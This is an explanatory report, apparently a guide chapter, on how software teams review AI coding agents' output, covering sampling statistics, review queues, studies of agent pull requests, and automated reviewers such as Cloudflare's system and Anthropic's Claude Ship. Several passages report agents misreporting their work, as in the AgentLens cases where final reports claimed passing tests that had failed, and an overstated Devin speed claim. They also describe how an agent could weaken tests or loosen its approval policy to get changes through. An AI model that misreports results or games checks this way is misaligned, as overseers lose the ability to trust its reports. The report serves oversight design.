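The billing team is testing a chatbot that answers customers' questions about invoice dates. An agent has graded 200 of the answers as right or wrong, and the team needs to check those grades too. A script picks 40 of the graded answers at random, and Tom grades them without seeing the agent's grades. He finds that the agent got three of the 40 wrong, an error rate of 7.5%.

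With so few answers, the true rate could be quite different. The simplest formula for a 95% interval gives a range from −0.7% to 15.7%, and an error rate can't be negative. Wilson's formula works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample (0.075), n is the sample size (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting interval is 2.6% to 19.9%. Another standard method gives 1.6% to 20.4%, so the range is about 2% to 20%, or four to 40 wrong grades among the 200. The calculation works only because the script chose the answers at random. If Tom had picked the ones that looked doubtful, he might have found more errors, but he couldn't have estimated the overall rate from them.

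The team wanted an error rate below 5%, and the sample doesn't show whether they have it. If they care only about these 200 answers, they need nine wrong grades or fewer. Tom can find out by checking the other 160, and he can stop early if he finds ten wrong grades, including those in the sample. If the true rate is 7.5%, he will probably reach ten after checking about 130 answers altogether.

If the team wants the agent to grade thousands of future answers, even all 200 answers are only a sample. Finding 15 errors in 200 would give an interval of 4.6% to 12%, which still includes 5%. Finding 30 errors in 400 would give an interval of 5.3% to 10.5%, so the team would know that the agent isn't good enough.

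To show that the rate is below 5%, Tom needs a new random sample and a limit on errors that he sets before he starts. With each of the limits below, an agent whose true error rate is 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing:

| New answers to check | Most errors allowed | Chance that an agent with a 2% error rate passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |
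| 311 | 9 | 90% |

The first row follows from 0.95^59, which is just under 5%. That test requires the fewest checks, but it would reject a good agent, one with a 2% error rate, 70% of the time. Tom would have to check 311 answers to give such an agent a good chance of passing.

The direction of the errors matters as well. Suppose the agent marked 180 of the 200 answers as right, so the chatbot appears to be 90% accurate. If 15 grades are wrong and all are too generous, the real figure is 82.5%. If the errors are split about evenly between too generous and too harsh, the real figure is still close to 90%.

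In all three errors Tom found, the agent had marked a wrong answer as right. Each time, a customer had asked about a late-evening renewal and the chatbot had worked out the date in UTC. Tom therefore corrects the agent's grading instructions and checks every question about a late-evening renewal before drawing another random sample.

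## Where human review breaks down

Tom spent an hour and a quarter reviewing the date-library change and found two faults, even though all the tests had passed. The billing team has time to do that for one pull request. But its six engineers then start giving agents most of their routine work, and a month later 24 pull requests arrive every day.

### Six engineers and 24 changes a day

Each engineer can spare two hours a day for review, which is enough for three changes at 40 minutes each. The team can therefore review 18 changes a day. That leaves six unreviewed each day, so the queue grows by 30 in a five-day week.

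If a changes arrive each day and the team can review c of them, the backlog after d working days is

(a − c) × d

A new change waits for a time equal to the backlog divided by c, the number of changes reviewed per working day. That wait is 30 / 18, or about 1.7 working days, after one week and about 6.7 working days after four weeks.

The team can let changes wait, review each one faster, or merge some of them unread. Suppose one change in five contains a fault, a 40-minute review catches 90% of these faults, and a 30-minute review catches 80%. With these invented rates, a week looks like this:

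| Response | Reviews in a week | Result after a week | Faults merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 90 at 40 minutes | 30 changes still in the queue | 1.8 |
| Skimming | 120 at 30 minutes | No queue | 4.8 |
| Merging unread | 90 at 40 minutes | 30 changes merged that nobody read | 7.8 |

Waiting lets the fewest faults through, partly because the team merges a quarter fewer changes. Merging changes unread lets the most through if the team picks them at random. If the team instead picks changes of which only one in 20 contains a fault, and the number of faults overall stays the same, about 3.8 faults get through. That is fewer than with skimming, but it is hard to know beforehand which changes are safe.

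The team could also avoid the choice by having each engineer review for 160 minutes a day instead of 120, hiring two more people, or starting fewer runs. Starting fewer runs loses little if the extra changes would only have joined the queue.

Queues form even when a team has enough time on average, because a reviewer can't save an idle hour on Monday for a busy Thursday. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average number of changes waiting or under review is

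ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of review time in use. The average is four changes at 80%, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%.

Changes that reviewers send back need a second review. If 13% of changes come back once, the billing team finishes about 16 changes with its 18 daily reviews. If 25% come back, it finishes about 14. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes the same shift at a software team that adopts an AI coding assistant, where people find more defects late in the process and review queues lengthen.

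### What happened at 718 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied what happened when companies adopted coding agents. They used records from Jellyfish, a company that measures the work of engineering teams. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the data covers 300 million events, such as commits and pull requests, from more than 700,000 employees between 2021 and March 2026.

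TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that the economists first worked out when each company began using agents, from direct measures of AI use and from GitHub activity. They then compared the change at companies that had adopted agents with the change over the same period at those that hadn't yet. If pull requests rose by 30% in the first group and 7% in the second, for example, they would attribute the difference of 23 percentage points to agents.

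The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. By the end of the study, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, so few companies without them were left for comparison in the months when agents were at their best.

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-written, gives the most detailed account of the results for the 718 companies. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* adds how many days reviews took.

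| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | Up 30% |
| Commits | Up 20% |
| Pull requests | Up 23% |
| Average size of a pull request | No significant change |
| Average time from opening a pull request to merging it | Up 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days |
| Share of pull requests where reviewers asked for changes | From 13% to about 25% |
| Comments per pull request | Up 35% |
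| Share of employees who review code | Up 14% |
| Issues resolved | No significant change |

The estimates in the last row rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work, but agents could have produced a smaller rise that went undetected. Companies also count a resolved issue the same whether it took an afternoon or a month, although Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of the tasks.

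### Worse drafts or stricter reviewers

Pull requests didn't get larger, so reviewers weren't simply reading more code in each one. Pipeline Mag infers that agents hand over work that is less finished than people's, so adding reviewers won't solve the problem. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton argue that better AI code could greatly reduce the bottleneck. But they report company averages and didn't measure the quality of the drafts directly.

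Stricter review rules could produce much the same numbers, even if the code is no worse than before. A junior engineer interviewed for the study said that a senior engineer now had to approve AI-generated code, because such code had caused outages. Only one person on the project could approve changes, and that person could review the junior engineer's work about once a week. A rule like this makes changes wait longer and subjects them to a more demanding reviewer.

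The volume of reviews may still matter. If each pull request sent back for changes was reviewed one more time, the 23% rise in pull requests and the higher rate of requested changes would together mean 36% more reviews. The share of employees reviewing rose by only 14%. The 49% increase covers the whole time between opening and merging, so some of it could come from longer waits rather than slower reading.

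Other evidence on draft quality is divided. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's paper that covered 500 companies, said code quality didn't seem to be suffering. But Jellyfish supplied the data and sells the analytics, and companies in that version may have relied more on assistants than on agents. To separate the effect of bad drafts from that of strict rules, researchers would need companies that adopted agents without changing who can approve what.

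### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry rather than an average.

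| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests where a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but not all of the increase came from AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was a rise to 1.46 times, though some other methods gave much smaller figures.

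The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Reviewers still did some careful work, and the number of pull requests with written comments rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

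The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. They call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

Merge and revert rates are weak measures of quality. A high merge rate may reflect more lenient reviewing, and the revert rate misses faults that engineers repair without reverting the change. Neither rate would show a a slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain. He et al. say they can't rule out such problems.

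AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than the same authors' other changes in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of review. This suggests reviewers had more to discuss, but not that they sent more work back.

### How the studies fit together

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied developers on GitHub whose use of AI tools they could track, more than 100,000 of them according to the abstract. By the time developers had moved from autocomplete through interactive agents to autonomous ones, their commits had risen by 180%, but the number of projects had risen by only 50% and releases, the finished versions that users can install, by 30%. Press reports of what appears to be a later version of the paper, with more than 500,000 developers, give increases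 of 240% in commits, 80% in projects and 30% in releases.

The economists explain this with a "weak link" model, in which a product must pass through every stage and the slowest stages limit total output. Faster coding helps less and less if people still review, test and release the result at their old speed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding of a 30% rise in releases and Chen and Stratton's finding that resolved issues rose by no more than 12% could both be right. The companies Chen and Stratton studied increased commits by only 20%. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study, the rise in releases was one-sixth of the rise in commits. At that ratio, a 20% rise in commits would mean a rise of about 3% in releases, too small for Chen and Stratton to have detected. The calculation is crude, since a release and a resolved issue are different things.

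The doubling that He and colleagues found is consistent with both results. They counted pull requests, which come early in the process, and the other two studies also found increases at that stage. They had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell how many more features its customers received.

The companies may also have responded differently to the same pressure. At the average company in Chen and Stratton's sample, people asked for more changes and pull requests waited longer. The company that He and colleagues studied merged many more changes with little or no human review. Of the billing team's options, the companies in the sample mostly chose waiting, while the other company mixed skimming with merging unread.

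IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Most of the drop from 741% to 20% therefore came before review, perhaps because developers threw much of the code away or put more of it in each pull request.

Failing builds may be another obstacle. Hiring more reviewers won't help a team ship more if its changes fail before anyone reads them. CircleCI, which sells continuous integration, looked at 28 million of its customers' automated runs. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch fell by 7%, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. These are a vendor's figures about its own customers, and they don't separate agents' code from people's.

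### Who reads an agent's pull request

In the smaller AIDev set of GitHub pull requests, 24.2% of those by agents received at least one formal review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* also counts ordinary comments and finds that 39.7% received either a review or a comment from an account other than the author's. About three in five had no recorded response from another account.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. Most of the agents' pull requests received no review, and other agents dominated the reviews of the rest. When people took part, they often told the agent what to do next instead of judging the work independently. Human pull requests were more likely to be reviewed only by people.

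Developers can read and merge their own agent's work without leaving a review, so a missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology tried to account for this by sorting 25,264 agent pull requests according to who reviewed and who committed to them. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that in 78.9% of the pull requests, one developer reviewed the agent's code, made any corrections and merged it.

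This habit probably has little to do with overload. The median repository opened only one or two agent pull requests in three months. Even among small teams that opened more than 30, most kept to a single reviewer. The pull requests date from May to July 2025, before the steep rise that He and colleagues saw at their company.

Pull requests with one reviewer merged 81.2% of the time, and those with several merged 80.3% of the time. These rates don't show that a second reviewer adds nothing, because pull requests with one reviewer were most often new features and those with several were most often fixes. Raida and Hou also didn't track any of the code after it was merged.

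Companies that build AI show a similar pattern in their public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI.

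That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors the researchers call fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. It had been about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests. These contributors already received less review than others, and agents seem to have widened the difference.

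### What the merged code does

Better evidence on quality comes from running the code after a merge. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, identified 1,262 agent changes meant to make software faster or less wasteful, in 582 repositories. Maintainers had merged 57% of those that were no longer open. The researchers then reran 30 merged changes to see whether they delivered what they claimed:

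| Result | Changes |
| --- | --- |
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Improved the software, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain, or slower than before | 9 |

Separately, 14 of the 30 changed what the software did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. A program can become faster by skipping a step that matters only in rare cases. It will then pass its tests but give some users a wrong answer, which in a billing service would be worse than no improvement.

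Because the sample had only 30 changes, the share that delivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The sample also included only changes that touched a test, so it may not represent the rest.

Qi and colleagues also reran 23 rejected changes that reported a measurement, and only six held up, compared with 18 of the 30 merged changes. This suggests that maintainers turn away many false claims. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers chose the two samples differently and used a shorter procedure for the rejected changes.

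*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 bug fixes that agents wrote and maintainers merged in 206 Python repositories. It used SonarQube, a program that looks for suspicious code without running it, to count the new problems that appeared between the version just before each merge and the version just after. Qi and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a merge is little indication of the quality of the resulting code. However, SonarQube's warnings are signs of risk rather than confirmed faults, and a fix that triggers no warnings can still repair the wrong thing.

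### Why faults get past reviewers

Reviewers can mistake a passing test for proof that an agent's claim is true. In one of Qi and colleagues' cases, a Devin agent rewrote the code that finds free time slots in the scheduling program Cal.com. It claimed to have cut the time from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds, and added a test that allowed two seconds. One maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, a second approved the change, and the first merged the pull request 1.1 hours after the agent opened it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. Even with a one-second limit, the test would pass code that took 14 times as long as the agent claimed.

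But maintainers in that study merged changes with tests no more often than changes without them, so tests alone don't seem to win approval. No study here has measured whether reviewers read less carefully after seeing that tests passed. The agent's own account of its tests deserves even less trust. Reviews in *AgentLens* (2026) describe agents claiming in their final reports that tests or code checks had passed when the record showed failures, and other cases where the agent had run only some of the requested tests.

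Reviewers seem to judge the source as well as the change. In Qi and colleagues' study, maintainers merged 31% to 37% of fixes when the agent had little or no record of success in the repository, and 70% when it had a good record. Acceptance varied even more with the repository's own history, from 33% in repositories that had merged few other agent pull requests to 84% in those that had merged many. This may be partly because projects with good records give agents easier tasks. A good record is a sensible reason to expect good work, but it can't show that a particular change works as described.

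People probably skim large changes, but the evidence is indirect. IT Brew's figures imply about five times as many lines per pull request, assuming all the code went into pull requests. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median change nearly doubled in size while the share of changes with written comments nearly halved. The company was also short of reviewers at the time, so larger changes may not have caused the drop in comments. None of these studies measured how long reviewers spent on each line.

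When the person who wrote the brief also approves the result, a mistake in the brief can survive both steps. Maya's brief left out accounts.py, and if she had also reviewed the result, she might well have missed that file again. Raida and Hou showed how common one-person review is, but whether it lets more faults through has not been measured.

Sometimes nobody involved knows the code well. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of pull requests written by a person and an AI together came from contributors without ownership of the codebase. Most of these joint pull requests closed without an explicit review. Among people working without AI, outsiders waited longer for a merge than core members did, but among those working with AI, contributors with little ownership got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members.

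Easy tasks could explain part of that. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, with small but statistically significant differences for Copilot and Codex. The researchers suggest that agents get smaller, better-defined jobs, such as updating documentation. These findings don't show what happens if a change breaks a year later, after the person who asked for it has moved on.

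A team can also lose its understanding of the system gradually, without any single bad approval. Reviewers learn about the code by asking questions, such as why a function exists, and they miss this when they simply press "approve". The rise in silent approvals and the falling review rate among fleet operators suggest that people are learning less this way, but neither study tested what the engineers knew. The billing team could test this with little effort by asking an engineer, once a month, to explain a recently merged change to someone who hasn't read it.

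### Open-source projects that didn't ask for the work

The billing team can reduce its queue by starting fewer runs, but the maintainers of a public project can't control how many pull requests strangers send. A volunteer with five hours a week has time for seven 40-minute reviews. One person with an agent can send more than seven pull requests in an evening with almost no effort.

This makes outright refusal understandable. Every unwanted change also delays the wanted ones, and the delay can drive contributors away. In an earlier study of abandoned pull requests, which Qi and colleagues cite, contributors most often said they gave up because the maintainers hadn't responded. A project that loses newcomers this way also loses potential future maintainers.

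According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), project policies on AI generally allow contributors to use it but require them to disclose it, keep a person involved and take responsibility for the result. Projects that adopted such policies had more disclosure and longer review discussions. It isn't clear that the policies caused this, since projects that already received a lot of AI-written work had the most reason to adopt them.

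There is a good case for accepting the work. In Qi and colleagues' sample, 18 of the 30 merged changes improved the software as promised, and a project with few volunteers may have had nobody else to make them. A ban would have turned these away along with the bad ones. It would also be hard to enforce and would mostly stop people who are honest about their tools, because a contributor can easily leave no trace of AI. Researchers found traces in 17% of pull requests at AI developers' repositories by the end of their study, and they treat that as a minimum for the same reason.

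Disclosure has the same weakness, but it is less of a burden on honest contributors and helps maintainers decide what to read first. Requiring contributors to take responsibility for a change helps only if someone checks that they understand it. A maintainer can ask them to explain one unusual line or say which existing function they considered using. Someone who understands the change can answer in a minute, although a determined cheat could pass the question to the agent.

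Projects can also protect their maintainers' time without trying to detect AI. A maintainer could allow each newcomer one open pull request, require a matching issue that the project has already agreed to fix, and close anything submitted without evidence that it works. These rules would slow down some good contributors, but they would apply equally to careless pull requests written by hand, which take just as long to review.

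## Automated reviewers and merging without a human reader

The billing team gets 24 pull requests a day and has time to review 18. It could leave some of the reading to an automated reviewer, a model-based system that comments on, approves or blocks pull requests. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that by June 2026 more than one in five reviews on GitHub already involved an agent.

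### How Cloudflare's reviewer works

Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, built an automated reviewer for its own engineers. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an early attempt that gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it.

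The later system splits the work between several agents. It runs as part of CI whenever an engineer opens a merge request, which is GitLab's name for a pull request:

1. The system puts the change in one of three risk tiers (trivial, lite or full), which determines the reviewers it gets, according to daily.dev.
2. A coordinator starts up to seven specialised reviewers, covering areas such as security, performance, documentation and the company's engineering rules.
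3. Each reviewer works in its own session. It can search the whole codebase, and it returns its findings in a fixed format.
4. The coordinator removes duplicates, judges how serious each problem is and posts a single comment.
5. It approves clean code and blocks the merge if it finds a serious problem.

When the engineer pushes a correction, the coordinator gets its earlier comment and the status of each finding, so it can check whether the engineer has fixed them. Another part of the system checks whether the repository's instruction file for agents is up to date. That could have caught the billing team's old rule about the date library.

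sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives the figures for the first 30 days:

| Measure | Reported figure |
| --- | --- |
| Merge requests | 48,095, in 5,169 repositories |
| Reviews | 131,246, or 2.7 per merge request |
| Median time per review | 3 minutes 39 seconds |
| Median cost per review | $0.98 |
| Merge requests where an engineer overrode the reviewer | 288 (0.6%) |

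Engineers often waited hours for a first review from a colleague, but the wait is now very short. An engineer can override the automated reviewer by writing "break glass" in a comment, which forces an approval.

The low override rate doesn't mean the reviewer was right 99.4% of the time, because the rate is a share of all merge requests, including the many that the reviewer presumably never blocked. It also leaves out faults that the reviewer approved and mistaken objections that engineers satisfied, which may be quicker than overriding them. None of these figures measures the reviewer's accuracy, which Cloudflare describes as impressive.

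Anthropic's Code Review is slower and more expensive. It takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25, according to the launch announcement by ClaudeOfficial, Anthropic's Reddit account. After Anthropic adopted it internally, the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, which suggests few false alarms, though some engineers may ignore a bad finding without marking it.

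Reviewing each of the billing team's 24 daily pull requests once at $20 would cost $480 a day. At Cloudflare's median price and 2.7 reviews per pull request, the daily bill would be about $64. The team can't tell from these prices which system would catch more of the faults in its code.

### How the Claude Code team stopped reading every change

Cat Wu told Willison in July 2026 that her team had spent more than six months reducing human review. At first people reviewed everything. The team then checked how well the automated reviewer did on particular files, and stopped requiring human review where it seemed to catch every problem. By July, changes to the "outer layers" of the product needed only automated review, but code owners still reviewed all changes to the most critical parts.

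Wu said the reviewer was catching "100% of the issues" in some files. This is the team's claim about its own product. The figure can only cover issues that someone eventually noticed, and it means little without a count of them.

In October the team published a fuller account. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims to spend as little human time on review as possible without causing more reverts or incidents. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* summarises the process. Before anyone opens a pull request, a separate agent usually reviews the change in a fresh context. Several agents then look for bugs in the pull request, and others vote on each finding. A security review runs separately. Every finding blocks the merge until someone fixes it or gives a reason for dismissing it.

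A classifier then decides how many people must approve the change:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a feature flag | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the cache, the automatic updater, the system prompt | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two approvals | Two |

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. A second classifier can send a change to a human reviewer even when the first has rated it low risk.

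After approval, the change joins a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the latest version of the main code to catch changes that work separately but fail together. New behaviour usually goes to Anthropic's employees first and then to the public in stages, so the team can correct many mistakes before most users see them. The billing team doesn't have this protection, because it can't take back an invoice that a customer has already received.

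From June to September, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, and the share it reverted fell by over 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The share could have fallen because agents were making more small, safe changes, or because engineers turned off faulty features with flags instead of reverting the code. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked the figures.

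The process also has problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that in another case a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. At the prices Anthropic quoted, 50 full reviews would cost $750 to $1,250, though these were presumably shorter and cheaper because they fitted into one night. The billing team's limit would have stopped them after two rounds.

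Other companies have lost human review without planning to, and without first testing which changes were safe to merge unread. Osmani cites data that Faros AI, which measures software teams, collected on 22,000 developers. As teams used more AI, merges without any review rose by 31.3% and incidents per pull request rose to about 3.4 times their earlier level. Faros sells to these teams, and the data doesn't show that the missing reviews caused the incidents.

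### Turning incidents into test cases

When a change causes an incident, the Claude Code team asks why the automated reviewer missed it, updates the reviewer to catch it, and adds the pull request to an evaluation set. Whenever someone changes the reviewer's instructions or wants to use a new model, the team reruns the whole set to make sure the reviewer hasn't got worse.

The billing team can start its own test set with the two faults Tom found in the date-library change. Each test case contains the code before the change, the brief, the faulty pull request, and the problem the reviewer should report. For renewals.py, the reviewer passes if it reports that the code takes today's date from UTC instead of the customer's time zone, but fails if it only gives a general warning to "check date handling".

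The set also needs correct changes, or a reviewer that objects to everything would get a perfect score. The team should run each case several times, because a model can catch a fault on one run and miss it on the next. The team should also keep some incidents out of the reviewer's instructions. If the instructions mention the exact mistake in renewals.py, passing that case is weak evidence that the reviewer would notice a similar mistake elsewhere.

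Testing the reviewer on past incidents measures how well it handles known faults. Even a perfect score can't show what happens when an agent makes a new kind of mistake, and the same limit applies to the replays OpenAI used to test its trajectory monitor.

### What Claude Ship can merge

When Anthropic launched Code Review, its announcement called approval "still a human call". Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation from April 2026 likewise explained that findings neither approved nor blocked a pull request. In November the company launched Claude Ship, which can approve changes. It combines Code Review with two new agents, both in beta:

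| Part | What it does | Can it approve? | What a person sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Review | Looks for problems and checks its own findings | No | Comments on the pull request |
| PR Steward | Fixes failing CI checks, merge conflicts and problems that reviewers raise | No | A comment after each push explaining what it changed and how to undo it |
| Claude Approvals | Applies the team's approval policy | Yes, if the policy allows it | An approval or a request for human sign-off |

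The team writes the policy in ordinary language and stores it as a file in the repository. The repository's existing rules and the developer's permissions still determine who can merge. But if the team has turned on GitHub's auto-merge and the policy permits it, GitHub can merge a change into the main code without a person reading it, as The Tech Portal found in Anthropic's documentation.

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes one change at Anthropic. A page of documentation wrongly implied that customers could use a certain key to get usage data for some plans. A product manager asked Claude Tag whether anyone was already fixing it, and Claude Tag opened a pull request. Code Review found nothing that should block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, and Claude Approvals passed it. The correction was merged that evening.

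Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, where Claude Approvals reports what it would decide without approving anything. It also warns that Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

According to Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, the policy can specify whether a change's author counts as one of the required human approvers. The billing team doesn't count the author, so Maya can't be the only person to approve work from her own brief. The team also requires a person to approve any change to the tests or the policy file. Otherwise PR Steward could make a failing check pass by weakening a test, or an agent could loosen the policy in one pull request and benefit from it in the next.

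### Source control for 30,000 merges a day

Anthropic reports that merges to its main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, and that source control, the system that stores and combines code changes, became its biggest development bottleneck. If a person spent 40 minutes reviewing each merge, 30,000 merges would take 20,000 hours a day, or two hours a day from each of 10,000 engineers.

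Anthropic replaced Git with its own system, Scion. Seven people built it, along with a code review tool and about half a dozen related systems, and moved the company over in five months. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* compares this with a similar but harder project at Google that took more than four years.

With Scion, Anthropic relies more on tests that run after a change is merged but before it is released, because a merge queue that locks the whole repository can't keep up with thousands of changes at once. Claude quickly repairs any conflicts. A merge no longer means that a change has passed every check, so the tests before release have to catch what the earlier checks missed.

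The engineers on the project now review the intent of each change instead of reading every line, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*. They think Claude writes code better than they do, but they still made the main design decisions and often had to stop it when it broke a basic constraint or built something too elaborate.

Reading for intent can catch an agent that is solving the wrong problem, but it wouldn't have caught the time-zone fault in the billing service, because the intent of that change was correct and the mistake was in a single line. A team that stops reading code line by line needs tests that cover such cases.

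Few companies have Anthropic's volume, and Anthropic doesn't offer Scion as a general replacement for Git. GitLab, which is building a competing system, warns that faster source control just moves the delay to testing, security review and release. *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (GitLab, 2026) reports that code pushes on GitLab's site rose by 50% in a year.

### Routing changes by risk

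Osmani suggests basing the amount of review on how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. He later co-wrote the Claude Code team's October account, which describes a similar approach, so it isn't independent support for his. For the billing service, the team also considers whether it can undo a mistake and whether its tests would catch one.

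It sorts its changes into four routes:

| Route | Suitable changes | Examples in the billing service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge after automated checks | Harmless if wrong and easy to undo | Spelling in the internal guide; a new chart that only staff can see |
| Merge, then review a random sample | Repetitive changes that strong tests cover | Replacing one library call with another where no date can change |
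| One human must approve | Ordinary product changes, tests, CI settings and new packages | A filter for the invoice list; any edit to helpers.py |
| The code owner must approve | Money, dates, permissions, customer data and anything the team can't undo | Due dates, refunds, deleting old invoices, the approval policy |

The kind of file isn't a reliable guide to risk. The change to same_date() was in a test helper, and it weakened 31 tests. Invoice wording that gives customers the wrong payment deadline can do as much harm as a fault in the code, so the team sends changes to payment terms to the code owner, along with changes to dates and money.

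A script chooses the route for each pull request from the list of changed files, using the strictest route that any of those files requires. A model can move the change to a stricter route, for instance if harmless-looking code affects a payment, but it can't choose a looser one. A mistake by the model can therefore waste the team's time but can't remove a review that the script requires.

This makes small pull requests more useful. Tom had asked the agent to split the date-library change into four pull requests. The dependency list and the new tests each need one human reviewer, and the date calculations need their code owner, Tom. The routine replacements can merge after the automated checks, and the team may read them afterwards. If the change had been one pull request, Tom would have had to approve all 1,200 lines.

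Suppose the team's 24 daily changes are divided like this:

| Route | Changes a day | Human reviews a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated checks | 8 | 0 |
| Random sample of one in three | 6 | 2 |
| One human | 7 | 7 |
| Code owner | 3 | 3 |

If a quarter of the reviewed changes need a second look, the 12 daily reviews become 15, three fewer than the team can do. The queue stops growing, but 12 changes a day now merge without a human reading them: all eight on the first route and four of the six on the second. The team needs to know whether those changes are safe.

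### What 300 clean changes prove

An engineer can estimate how often the automated reviewer misses defects by checking changes it has already approved. If she checks 300 randomly chosen changes and finds no defects, the result only sets an upper limit on the true rate, as with Tom's check of the agent's grades.

If a fraction p of approved changes contains a missed defect, the chance of finding none in n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample comes from

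(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a large n, the answer is close to 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean changes, p could be about 1%. At 50 merges a day, that would mean one defective merge every two days:

| Clean changes checked | Highest plausible rate of missed defects | Defective merges at 50 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 4.9% | More than two a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every two days |
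| 1,000 | 0.3% | About one every seven days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days |

Fifty merges a day isn't unusual for a mid-sized company. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74. The number of incidents per change stayed roughly constant, so total incidents rose too.

The true rate may be far below these limits, but a team that drops human review accepts the risk that it isn't. If the engineer finds one missed defect among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. It also rises if she overlooks some defects herself. If she catches 90% of them, the limit for a clean sample of 300 is about 1.1%.

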